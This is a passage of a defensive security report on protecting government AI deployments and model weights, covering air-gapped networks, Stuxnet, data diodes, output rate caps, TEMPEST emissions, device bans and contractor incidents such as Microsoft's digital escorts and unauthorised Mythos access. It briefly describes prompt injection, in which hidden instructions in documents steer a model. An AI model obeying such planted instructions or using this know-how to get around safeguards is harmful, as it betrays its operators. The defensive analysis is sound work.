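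After the 2008 breach, the Pentagon merged its scattered cyberdefence task forces into one headquarters, US Cyber Command, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered in June 2009 and which began work in May 2010. Lynn described three overlapping lines of defence: up-to-date security software and firewalls, sensors that detect intrusions, and automatic defences that draw on intelligence from the National Security Agency. He said defenders must also hunt for intruders inside their own networks. The automatic defences scan traffic where military networks meet the open internet, so they would have done little about a drive carried in by hand. The drive ban and the hunting inside the network address the 2008 case more directly.

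### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of malware reaching an isolated plant. It got into Iran's nuclear facilities and made the fast-spinning centrifuges that enrich uranium destroy themselves. Sella Nevo, lead author for RAND's report on model weights, discussed it in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that Stuxnet exploited at least four flaws unknown to the software's makers and could spread in several ways, including by USB drive.

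How it first got inside is less certain. RAND cites two press accounts, one about a mole working for the Dutch and the other about suppliers the attackers hacked. Both could be true. In either case, the attackers relied on people or companies with a legitimate reason to be at the plant, and the plant's checks on what they brought in failed.

Microsoft patched the Windows flaws, but over the following decade it had to fix more than ten other critical flaws related to one of them, according to the Slovak security company ESET (2021). A plant without an internet connection gets such fixes only when somebody carries them in.

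Stuxnet collected some information about engineering projects on the machines it infected, as SecurityWeek notes, but its main purpose was damage. Sabotage requires getting something into an isolated network, but not getting data back out. The same is true for an attacker who wants to change what an AI model tells an analyst, so controls on outgoing data wouldn't stop the attack.

### Fifteen years of infected drives

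In 2021, ESET compared all 17 sets of malicious programs publicly known to target air-gapped networks, four of which had emerged in the first half of 2020. All 17 were built for spying, attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to cross the gap. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using sound, radio signals or another hidden physical channel, although academic researchers regularly demonstrate new ones. It advised defenders to block the methods attackers are known to have used before worrying about techniques seen only in laboratories.

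Most of the frameworks let the attacker work entirely from a distance. The attacker first infected an internet-connected computer, and the malware reached the isolated network when someone carried a drive there from that computer. An air gap can therefore be only about as strong as the ordinary office computers on the other side of it. In the rarer cases with no connected computer, ESET concluded that someone on site must have helped.

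The gap still greatly hindered the attackers. About half of the frameworks could only bring data out, so their operators could not send new instructions once the malware was inside. Operators of the rest had to wait for the next drive to send theirs. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that malware that can do all this is hard to write, and that occasional contact is much worse for an attacker than a continuous connection. He thought an air gap was clearly better than being online, though "definitely not impenetrable".

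Attackers have continued to target isolated networks. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that targeted air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group used a newer, more modular toolset against a government organisation in a European Union country. ESET did not name the embassy's country or the organisation, and neither victim has explained which safeguard failed.

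### What the public record leaves out

These intrusions usually become public years after they happen. ESET dated one tool to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014, according to SecurityWeek. GoldenJackal's embassy operation took five years to become public. The press reported the 2008 infection within months, first on a Wired blog, but the first official confirmation was Lynn's 2010 article, according to NDTV's *How spy used flash drive to infect US military computers*.

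Part of the delay in finding this malware comes from the air gap itself. Security companies find new malware largely through data their products send from customers' machines, and isolated machines send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot. The lack of any known case involving sound or radio is also weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, since antivirus software looks for malicious files and would probably miss a receiver in the next room.

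The list of 17 frameworks may leave out many others. ESET knew of three of them only from the Vault 7 leak, a set of internal CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. The documents describe tools in use between 2013 and 2016, yet ESET had never found a sample of any of the three. Three is a small number, but in this one case outsiders could compare an agency's own list of tools with what defenders had caught.

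The public record also leaves out attempts that air gaps defeated, so there is no way to calculate a success rate. RAND's scores are still expert judgement, and the known cases neither confirm nor refute them. The cases do show that such attacks can succeed, and that several states or state-like groups have thought them worth the expense.

### The networks next to the classified ones

An outsider can learn a lot without crossing an air gap. Lynn wrote that adversaries had taken thousands of files from the networks of the United States, its allies and its industry partners, including weapons blueprints, operational plans and surveillance data. He added that defence contractors' networks lack the protection that military networks have. A decade later, the SolarWinds hackers got into networks at the Pentagon and several other departments through a software update.

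Some leaks are accidental. RAND cites a BBC report that people had sent millions of emails meant for the US military to addresses in Mali, which end in .ml rather than .mil. It also cites a 2017 case in which a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street. The drive held details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

Most of the Pentagon's AI use, through GenAI.mil, is on unclassified networks that are not separated from the internet. Separation protects the smaller deployments on secret and top secret networks, but the people who staff, supply and schedule those deployments do much of their paperwork on unclassified systems.

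### Why the gap never stays closed

Data and equipment still have to move in and out of an isolated network regularly. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the examples of security updates and training data going in and finished models coming out. Repair crews also bring in diagnostic equipment, and analysts bring in reports from less secret networks and take their own conclusions back out.

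Software updates conflict with keeping a network isolated. At SL3, RAND calls for critical security fixes on production systems within seven days. A network that keeps to this schedule may have to open its gap almost every week, while one that opens it rarely will run software with known flaws. ESET quotes its researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas as warning that air gapping does not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

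Classified networks also connect to the internet by accident. Many secret and top secret networks test for this automatically with a harmless program that tries to reach the internet from inside and raises an alarm if it succeeds. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year, but it isn't clear whether that figure covers one network or all of them. It would mean a lapse on most days for a single network, but would be a fairly good record across hundreds.

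The rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. When a service that many people depend on breaks down, the quickest repair may involve plugging in an outside device. RAND's SL5 forbids this even during an outage. That rule becomes harder to follow as people come to rely on the AI system, as they quickly did at Los Alamos.

### Approved media, data diodes and cross-domain systems

The simplest safeguard is to set computers to refuse any device the organisation has not approved, which RAND expects from SL3 upward. At SL5, anything that leaves the isolated network on a drive, a disc or paper needs approval from several people, and the storage device must be encrypted, easy to destroy and low in capacity. RAND suggests a capacity at least 100 times smaller than the weights and considers optical discs a good candidate. An ordinary DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, so someone would need more than 200 of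 them to take out a terabyte.

A data diode replaces the drive with a cable that carries data in only one direction. It typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no path back. A diode pointing into a secret network can deliver updates and reports without letting secrets out through that link. It doesn't check what it delivers, so malware can still get in, but the malware can't use that link to send data out. Diodes can also point outwards from a protected system. At SL4, RAND suggests using one to send activity logs to a separate isolated network, where an intruder who has taken over the original system cannot edit them.

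A chatbot needs traffic both ways. If analysts with secret clearances want to use a model on a top secret network, their questions could go up through a diode, but the answers have to come down, and the model may have drawn on top secret documents to write them. A cross-domain system handles these transfers. It sits between networks of different classification levels, inspects all traffic between them and blocks what the rules do not allow. Some transfers also need a person's approval.

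Inspection works best on data with a fixed form, such as a position report that contains only a time and a pair of coordinates. Software can check that each field holds what it should and reject everything else. An AI model's answer is free text, and it can reveal a secret in a paraphrase that shares no words with the original document, so a filter that looks for classification markings or forbidden terms would miss it. Reviewers could read every answer, but this would remove most of the speed that made the model useful. Running a separate copy of the model at each classification level, with access only to documents at or below that level, is safer. This requires more hardware, and each copy adds another set of weights to guard.

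### Carrying in a new model

New model versions are unusually large deliveries, and they arrive often. A site that took monthly versions from three developers would receive 36 a year, each perhaps a terabyte of numbers that no person can read. A digital signature can show that a file is exactly the one the developer sent, but supplier checks have to address whether it was sound when it left the developer.

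A diode suits this job well. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to arrive, and no one can send it back over the same link. Hand delivery, as with o3 at Los Alamos, also works, but someone could use the same drive to carry a terabyte out. The sensible rule is to destroy any such drive before it leaves the building.

Changes to the software around the model arrive more often than new weights. Under its terms with the Pentagon, for example, OpenAI updates its own filters. For code that controls access to the weights, RAND's SL4 requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it, to give several people time to notice problems. The delay would also slow urgent fixes.

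Documents need checking as well, because they can contain hidden instructions that a model follows as if its user had given them, an attack known as prompt injection. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate area until an automatic detector and a human reviewer have both cleared it. They also want a record of which detector version checked each item, so that staff can recheck old material when the detector improves. They admit that current detectors are not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

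For this reason an air gap solves less than some of its supporters suggest. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for national defence because outside cloud providers can see every question their customers ask. That is true, and it is a strong argument given how much questions reveal (section 1). But the report also lists prompt injection among the risks of cloud models, and an air gap doesn't remove that risk, because a poisoned document works just as well after someone has carried it across. A cloud can also be isolated, as OpenAI's classified deployment shows by running in a cloud that serves a classified network.

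### Limiting how fast data can leave

If attackers get in, a cap on outgoing data can still make the weights take too long to steal, because they are much larger than anything the system normally needs to send.

At one megabit per second, a speed chosen only for illustration, a terabyte of model weights (eight trillion bits) would take about 93 days to copy out of a network. A 60-kilobyte document (480,000 bits) would take about half a second. Defenders would therefore have far more time to notice the theft of the weights before it finished.

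RAND's own limits are tighter. This table converts them to average speeds for a one-terabyte model.

| Limit | Average speed | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Time for a 60-kilobyte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 1 megabit per second | 1,000 kilobits per second | 93 days | 0.5 seconds |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 2.5 kilobits per second | 100 years | 3 minutes |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 38 seconds |
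| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 152 kilobits per second | 20 months | 3 seconds |

The limits cover different things, so they are not necessarily looser at higher security levels, though they appear to be. The SL3 limit applies only to users who are allowed to run their own programs on the machines that hold the weights, and an organisation can choose another safeguard instead. The SL4 limit covers every network connection out of the protected system, and the hardware has to enforce it. The SL5 limit covers everything that leaves a completely isolated network, including drives and paper, and applies in addition to the SL4 limit.

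A defender should also assume that a thief needs less than the full terabyte, because compressed versions of models work fairly well and a part of some models might be useful by itself. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. At one megabit per second, a tenfold reduction cuts the transfer time from 93 days to about nine.

Even the strictest limit in the table lets a document out in three minutes. Such a limit would slow someone collecting answers in bulk, for example to train an imitation of the model, but it would barely slow a spy who wanted one summary of forty secret reports. Thiergart and colleagues put their limit around an inner zone that holds the weights, inside a larger air-gapped network. Answers have to leave the inner zone to reach the analysts, so protecting those answers depends on the outer boundary and the people working within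 it.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such caps are worth having, and much of the dispute may depend on how many people use the model. If 2,000 analysts each received 20 three-kilobyte answers on 250 working days a year, the model would send out 30 gigabytes a year, within the 50 gigabytes that SL4 would allow for a one-terabyte model. A service as busy as GenAI.mil, with perhaps 50 million answers in five months, would send out about 360 gigabytes a year, seven times the allowance, before counting images or files. The operator could spread the users across eight isolated copies of the model, but would then have eight sets of weights to protect.

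Operators can also send less data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results, and keeping systems that use a lot of data inside the inner zone. They don't set a number for the cap because they say it should depend on the size of the model and on the attacker. They warn that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and that organisations need other controls when they aren't.

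RAND warns that limiting the rate of output may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. A 20-gigabyte model would pass through the one-megabit-per-second connection in less than two days.

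## How are wireless links and stray signals controlled?

A cap on outgoing data protects a network only if all of that data crosses the capped link, and a wireless device can open another way out. A phone plugged into a computer on an isolated network, perhaps only to charge, may connect that network to the internet. At 10 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for a phone, a terabyte of weights would take about nine days to leave, regardless of the limit on the approved link.

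A spy can also intercept radio signals without entering the building. To tap a cable, someone has to reach it, but a Wi-Fi signal passes through most walls, and anyone in range can record it. Good encryption keeps the recording unreadable, but it doesn't hide that a device is transmitting or where it is.

### Phones and wearables in secure rooms

A phone contains a microphone, a camera and several radios, and an intruder who has taken it over could listen to a room without the phone's owner knowing. Smart watches and wireless earphones pose a similar but smaller risk. Governments therefore keep these devices out of SCIFs and similar rooms. The Pentagon's current ban dates from a May 2018 memorandum, which the DoD Office of Inspector General summarized in December 2025. The ban covers government and personal phones, and any other mobile device that transmits, stores or records data. Staff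 may carry phones in corridors and other common areas, and they can apply for an exemption.

A ban like this relies on people remembering and obeying it. After a National Guard member leaked classified documents in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day security review and then, on 30 June, issued a memorandum with 14 directives. One of them, according to DefenseScoop's *Sec. Austin issues new guidance to streamline Pentagon’s protection of classified information* (2023), ordered every part of the department to set up a programme to detect electronic devices in SCIFs and special access programme rooms. Austin also wanted a central system for tracking all these rooms. Without one, the department could not tell how many rooms needed detectors.

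Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, gives the deadline for detection systems as 30 September 2024. The Pentagon hasn't said publicly how many rooms met it, so outsiders can't tell how far the work has got. It may have a good reason, since a progress report would help a spy work out where to look. Cost and disruption probably matter too. In an account of the review on the website of Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, officials said they had to balance security against getting information to the people who need it.

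Detectors generally pick up the radio signals that phones and watches give off. They can raise false alarms when a phone is in the next room, and they can't find a recorder that transmits nothing, so they supplement lockers and guards rather than replace them. They still seem worth the money, since RAND rates planting a device as much easier for a criminal group than evading the entry controls.

### The satellite dish on the USS Manchester

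In 2023 the USS Manchester, a US Navy combat ship, sailed to the western Pacific with a satellite internet terminal that its captain didn't know about. The Navy restricts crews' internet access at sea, partly to save bandwidth for the mission and partly for security. According to the Navy's investigation, much of which Navy Times (2024) obtained, the ship's senior enlisted leader and more than 15 chief petty officers conspired to buy, install and use a Starlink terminal, which cost $2,800. They fixed the dish to an outside deck and kept the Wi-Fi to themselves. Each paid either $62.50 a month or a one-time fee of $375, and they used the connection to check sports scores, text home and stream films.

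Rumours reached the captain within weeks, but the senior enlisted leader repeatedly denied them. The captain and her second-in-command searched only the inside of the ship, three times between May and August. During the July search, an unfamiliar network appeared on their phones with a name that suggested a printer. The ship had no such printers, but neither officer investigated, and the captain told the crew that no hidden network existed.

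A civilian technician found the dish on 18 August while installing an authorised satellite system. An officer who heard about it that day didn't tell the captain, who learned of it second-hand six days later. The senior enlisted leader showed the captain doctored usage charts before confessing on 26 August.

The hidden network was dangerous even though Navy Times mentions no link between it and the ship's own systems. A satellite terminal has to transmit to work, so the ship was giving off a signal that its captain could not take into account. The chiefs' phones were also on the open internet throughout the deployment, without the Navy's filters.

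The search failed because the officers relied on asking questions, looking around and checking their own phones. Equipment that shows where a signal is strongest would probably have led them to the source in May. The senior enlisted leader had a background in Navy intelligence and a master's degree with a concentration in information security, so a lack of training was not the problem.

A court-martial convicted the senior enlisted leader in March 2024 of dereliction of duty, false statements and obstruction of justice, and reduced her in rank. Accounts of what happened to the others differ. Navy Times, citing the investigation, reported that the chiefs who used, paid for, hid or knew about the system received administrative punishment. *Navy Confirms Just One More Chief, Officer Punished for Illicit Wi-Fi Network* (2024) reported that 18 chiefs went before a disciplinary hearing and that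 the Navy punished one of them and one officer. The Navy had already begun fitting authorised satellite internet to some of its ships when the technician spotted the dish, and this may be more useful than the discipline that was the main focus of the public response.

### The Defense Secretary's office

In April 2025, two people told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had an unsecured internet line in his Pentagon office, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth had an unsecured internet line set up in his office*. ABC News' *Hegseth used Signal app connected to 'dirty line' on personal computer* (2025) confirmed this with two sources. A "dirty line" connects directly to the public internet, bypassing the Pentagon's filters. Other Pentagon offices have used such lines to reach websites that the department blocks. Hegseth reportedly wanted his for Signal, a commercial encrypted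 messaging app, and at times had three computers around his desk: one for classified work, one for sensitive work and his own. A Pentagon spokesman said Hegseth had never used Signal on his government computer, but that statement doesn't cover his personal one.

The inspector general described a different arrangement, though the two may overlap. In February 2025 the secretary's communications staff installed a system that let him see and control his personal phone from inside his office while the phone stayed outside. Staff removed it by late April. Hegseth called it a compliant solution. Inspectors could not observe it in use, so they could not determine whether it met the department's rules. Keeping the phone outside removes its microphone and camera from the room, which is much of the device ban's purpose. But the system also puts a screen of unfiltered messages next to a classified computer,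 which makes it easy to copy from one to the other by hand.

On 15 March 2025, shortly before American strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, Hegseth sent a Signal group the launch times and types of the aircraft. The group included a journalist whom someone had added by mistake. Most of the details matched an email that US Central Command had classified as secret the night before. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported these findings in December 2025:

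- Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information.
- He broke department rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app for nonpublic information.
- He and his office failed to preserve the messages as the law requires, and some had deleted themselves.
- Had the Houthis obtained the message, they might have been able to counter the aircraft or move out of the way.

Hegseth declined an interview. In a written statement he said that "there were no details that would endanger our troops or the mission".

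The message went to the wrong person because Signal let any organiser add a member, and nothing checked whether that member had a clearance. No one has suggested that an outsider broke the app's encryption. An approved system would have tied each account to a known official. Hegseth spent that day in a temporary SCIF at his home, and inspectors found that he could have sent the same updates using its secure equipment.

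### Why people go around the approved tools

The inspector general made no recommendation about Hegseth's use of Signal because it considered this one instance of a department-wide problem. A companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), examined that problem using seven earlier reports from 2021 to 2024. Some staff used commercial apps because the apps seemed secure, and others because they had no approved tool that worked. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, for example, some used their own laptops, printers and phones because their offices had not prepared for so much remote work.

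Air Force personnel at a logistics hub in Romania used personal devices and public networks to coordinate weapons deliveries to Ukraine. Their command had given them neither the right equipment nor clear guidance on what was classified. The inspectors recommended providing both, and have since closed all their recommendations from that case. At the American headquarters that coordinates aid to Ukraine, new written procedures also improved practice, though most of the follow-up recommendations were still open. These modest results suggest that equipment and clear instructions change behaviour.

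Progress across the department is slower. Of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports, 22 remained open in September 2025. The Pentagon's chief information officer conceded that current tools do not fully meet commanders' need to exchange unclassified messages with allied forces. But the same office refused to add the risks of unapproved apps to the annual cyber training, calling the addition redundant. The inspectors also asked for a department-wide assessment of how many people use such apps, but the office of the under secretary for intelligence and security offered a smaller one.

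Congress has since dealt with part of the problem. CyberScoop reported that the compromise defence bill for fiscal 2026 requires the department to give its senior leaders, and others on sensitive missions, mobile phones that meet a list of security requirements. The bill became law, and a House Armed Services Committee document cites it as Public Law 119-60. The phone requirement doesn't cover personal phones, and it helps only if officials use the government ones.

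### Classified data over commercial wireless

The National Security Agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies send classified data over commercial wireless networks if two independent layers of encryption protect it. The programme is for people who have to handle classified information away from a wired desk. Agencies traditionally needed encryption devices built to government specifications, which are expensive and awkward to carry. Under the programme, an agency picks commercial products from an NSA list, assembles them according to an NSA design for the intended use, such as office Wi-Fi or mobile phones, and registers the result.

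The device encrypts a message with one product, then encrypts the result with another. The phone company, or anyone recording the radio signal, sees only the outer layer, and someone who breaks that layer finds a second encrypted message underneath. As with RAND's layers, the two products have to fail independently. Two brands built on the same free software library could fail together, so the agency has to check what software each product is built on.

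Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea, which they call the NSA's "Rule of Two", to cables. Their draft requires every link between sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. Traffic from the zone that holds the weights must also run through hardened or alarmed conduit when it leaves the building. This standard for buried cables is stricter than the Pentagon's for classified phones, but the draft also assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale.

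Both layers of encryption end at the phone, which has to decrypt the message to display it. An intruder on the phone, or a thief who can unlock it, can read what the user can. The organisation therefore needs to know which phones it has issued and who holds them, so that it can cancel a phone's access when it goes missing. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024), a heavily redacted report from December 2024, covered how these devices are tracked. Air Force Times (2024) reported that several commands, and the agency that provides the department's IT support, had inaccurate inventories of the devices. They had also left technical requirements out of user training and had not reviewed their incident response plans annually, according to Nextgov's *Several Pentagon commands failed to keep good track of classified mobile devices* (2024).

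### TEMPEST

Some signals come from equipment that has no radio. When a circuit switches, its changing current creates an electromagnetic field, which spreads through the air and can travel along power cables or metal pipes. If the field's pattern depends on the data, a sensitive receiver may be able to recover some of that data. Encryption doesn't help, because the signal comes from the machine that handles the data in readable form. TEMPEST is the government's name for these unintended signals and for the protection against them.

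According to an NSA history declassified in 2007, the discovery that encryption equipment can leak readable signals dates to the Second World War. An engineer at Bell Laboratories noticed that a teleprinter encryption machine produced spikes on an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory, and found that he could read the original message from the spikes. Military officials doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers then set up about 80 feet from a military cipher centre in New York, recorded signals for an hour and recovered about three-quarters of the text.

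Bell proposed to shield the machine, filter its power and signal lines, and mask the signals that remained. The modified machine was cumbersome, so the Army instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. Interest faded after the war, until the CIA rediscovered the effect in 1951.

The safeguards haven't changed much since. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded rooms, a conditioned power supply that prevents anyone from reading activity off the electrical line, and shielded racks for the machines that hold the weights. They also separate "red" areas, where protected information may exist in readable form, from "black" areas with no network path to that information.

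Distance can partly replace shielding. In open space a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so at 100 metres it is a hundredth of what it is at 10 metres. A shield that cuts the power to a millionth (60 decibels) has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in distance. A data centre in the middle of a large guarded site may therefore need less shielding than an office on a city street. Distance is less reliable against signals that follow a cable, so the power supply needs its own protection.

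Academic researchers have shown that the power use and electromagnetic emissions of AI chips can reveal information about the model running on them. The countermeasures are again shielding, filtered power and strict control over who gets near the hardware. Researchers have also found that the size and timing of encrypted chatbot traffic can hint at the subject of a conversation. Operators can counter this by padding messages to uniform sizes and sending answers in larger, less regular batches.

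It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because there are no known cases and RAND's experts disagree. For most government sites, a forgotten phone is probably a more likely problem. Builders can add lockers and detectors to a finished room in weeks, but Thiergart and colleagues want the shielding designed into the building as far as possible, so an agency planning a new site has to decide on shielding before better evidence exists.

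### How far should a wireless ban reach?

At SL4, RAND bans all devices near the weights and unauthorised devices elsewhere. At SL5, it calls for most communication to be disabled in hardware. The SL5 Standard instead bans wireless devices outright and requires wired connections throughout the red areas. Any system with network access to protected information has to be in a red area, even in a remote office, so the ban covers the desks of everyone who uses the network as well as the machine room.

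The rule changes little for government facilities on secret or top secret networks, where staff already leave their phones at the door. It would change much more for an AI company, whose engineers would spend their working days in such rooms. GenAI.mil couldn't work under the rule, because people use it from ordinary offices.

The burden a wireless ban places on staff is easy to underestimate. Their children's schools and their doctors can't reach them in these rooms for hours at a time. Some hearing aids and insulin pumps use radio, so the facility needs an exemption process quick enough not to keep people out of their jobs. Desk telephones and lockers close to the door help. The chiefs on the Manchester wanted sports scores and messages from home, and a ban without a substitute gives people a reason to get around it.

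A substitute isn't always enough, as Hegseth's case shows. In both cases, the person who broke the rule was someone others would find hard to challenge. The senior enlisted leader on the Manchester was responsible for crew discipline, and Hegseth ran the department. A detector doesn't depend on a junior employee's willingness to confront a superior, though somebody still has to act on the alarm.

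Field units have the hardest trade-off, because ships, vehicles and temporary headquarters can't rely on cables alone. With OpenAI's cloud-only deployment, every question from the field has to travel over a link, usually a wireless one. Text doesn't need a fast link. A three-kilobyte answer takes 2.5 seconds at 9,600 bits per second, a speed old telephone modems could reach. Photographs and video need far more bandwidth. Two layers of encryption would protect the contents, but transmitting at all can reveal a unit's position, so commanders will sometimes have to go without the model.

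The alternative is to put a model on the unit's own equipment. If the model is open, an enemy who captured the machine would not gain any secret weights. But the machine would also store secret questions and documents, so the unit would need a way to destroy them quickly.

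## How safe are the contractors and devices that connect from outside?

Private companies do much of the work that keeps a government AI system running, so a facility that bans all phones from its rooms can still have outsiders in its systems all day. Contractors' staff may work in the building, in a company office or in another country. Anyone who takes over a device they work from can see what its user sees and do what its user can do.

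### Who works on the system from outside the government

| Who | What access the work requires | Usual endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrators | Control over servers, storage and network settings, often enough to reach customers' data | A company workstation, or a terminal in an accredited room for classified networks |
| AI company engineers | Loading new weights, updating filters, tracing faults, sometimes with sight of questions and answers | A company laptop for unclassified work, a terminal on the classified network otherwise |
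| Integrators, who connect the model to other software | Wide rights over document stores and user accounts | A company or government laptop, often in the customer's office |
| Evaluators, who test the model | Large numbers of test questions, sometimes with the filters off | Their own firm's computers and an access key, or a terminal on site |
| Subcontractors to all of these | Whatever the firm above them passes on | Anything from a managed laptop to a personal one |

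Administrators deserve the most attention because their accounts can change the system for everyone, while an analyst's account gives access only to the documents that one job requires.

Much of this work is remote administration, which means managing a server from another location. The administrator's computer connects to a gateway, which checks the administrator's identity, opens a session on the server and, in a well-run system, records every command. On a classified network, the administrator's computer is a terminal in an accredited room, so nobody can connect from home. Unclassified systems can allow administrators to connect from ordinary offices, where the safety of the session depends heavily on the laptop and the person using it.

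OpenAI uses its filters on the classified deployment to check for itself whether the Pentagon is keeping to the agreed limits, so software the company controls has to process the questions and answers. The published terms don't settle how much of that text OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers can read, or on which devices.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held data at IL4 and IL5, the most sensitive levels below classified. The case did not involve an AI model, but GenAI.mil also runs at IL5.

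Department rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. Microsoft therefore placed an American with a security clearance, called a digital escort, between the foreign engineer and the system. The engineer took on a repair job through an online ticket, an escort in the United States picked it up, and the two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort entered them into the federal cloud. At the staffing company Insight Global, a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month with engineers in China.

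The foreign engineer formally never touched the system but in practice decided what happened on it, and the escort often couldn't judge whether it was safe. In January 2025, Insight Global advertised an escort job at a starting rate of $18 an hour, with a secret clearance as the main requirement. One escort told ProPublica that people got the jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said the escort provided "a recording and a witness". He conceded that an escort would not recognise a harmful script with an innocent name, though he thought the damage it could do was limited.

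Cost explains much of this. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, said the Pentagon had raised the idea of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He thought that would be too expensive for the government and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Federal guidelines already allowed escorts for maintenance work in restricted offices, but only if the escorts were technically qualified.

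Several people objected to the use of escorts. A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed it before it began, and a project manager at Lockheed Martin, which helped hire the early escorts, doubted that the pay would attract the right people. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. The inspector general of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, took sworn testimony from him and three others, then closed the case and referred it to management. A year later, DISA's spokesperson at first could not find anyone who had heard of escorts.

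Microsoft said its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that its other safeguards included automated code checks and a review of requests by an employee in the United States. It also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But the security plan it gave the Pentagon, which ProPublica later obtained, does not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, so officials who relied on the plan were unlikely to ask about them.

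It is unknown whether any escorted engineer misused the access. Chinese law gives officials broad power to collect data, and an engineer in China would find it hard to refuse them. Even an honest engineer would learn details of how the federal cloud works.

Microsoft announced within the month that it had stopped using engineers in China on Defense Department clouds. In August, Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an investigation into whether those engineers had put anything into the code, and a new outside audit. The letter was milder than a "cure notice", which ProPublica explained could have led to the end of contracts.

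The Pentagon rewrote its cloud rules in September, while the investigation was still under way. According to ProPublica, the department now requires that:

- only people from "non-adversarial countries" work on its cloud systems
- escorts are technically qualified in whatever they supervise
- logs identify the escort, the escorted worker and that worker's country, and record the commands they ran

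The Pentagon kept the practice of escorting. In July Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported, but the following month his department said that some might be "an acceptable risk". Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for other federal agencies, and it declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the Pentagon work. The requirement for qualified escorts directly addresses the main failure, but the logs help only if somebody competent reads them.

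### The unauthorised use of Mythos

Anthropic had a different problem with a contractor in April 2026, during a commercial rollout rather than a government deployment. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven outside launch partners and about 40 other organisations received access for defensive work. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat room had been using the model since the day it was announced.

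Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The company said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The other early details come from Bloomberg, which received screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. Bloomberg reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's past naming habits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, added that the group knew those habits from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity, had not used the model for cyberattacks,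 and still had access when Bloomberg published.

Knowing a web address should not be enough to gain access. The later report that contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key (section 2) probably describes the same incident, since the month, the model and the two weeks of access all match, and a key would explain how the group got in. If so, the main failure was that the key worked for a restricted model its holders had no need to use.

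David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". Simple arithmetic supports him. If 50 organisations each gave 40 people access, and each person had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 30 people, it would be 3%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but that is a guess.

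### The rules that follow government data

Some security rules still apply when government information moves to a contractor's computers. The main set for controlled unclassified information (CUI) is NIST SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. A contract clause has required defence contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171 for years. The version in force for them, Revision 2, has 110 requirements.

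For most of that time the Pentagon largely took contractors' word that they complied. It set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check, and made it a regulation with the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). CMMC has three levels:

- Level 1 covers routine contract information that is not meant for the public. A firm checks itself every year against 15 basic requirements.
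- Level 2 covers CUI and all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. The firm assesses itself or, under the original plan, hires an accredited outside assessor. Either way it reaffirms its compliance every year.
- Level 3 covers the most critical CUI, which state-backed hackers are likely to want, and involves an assessment by government staff.

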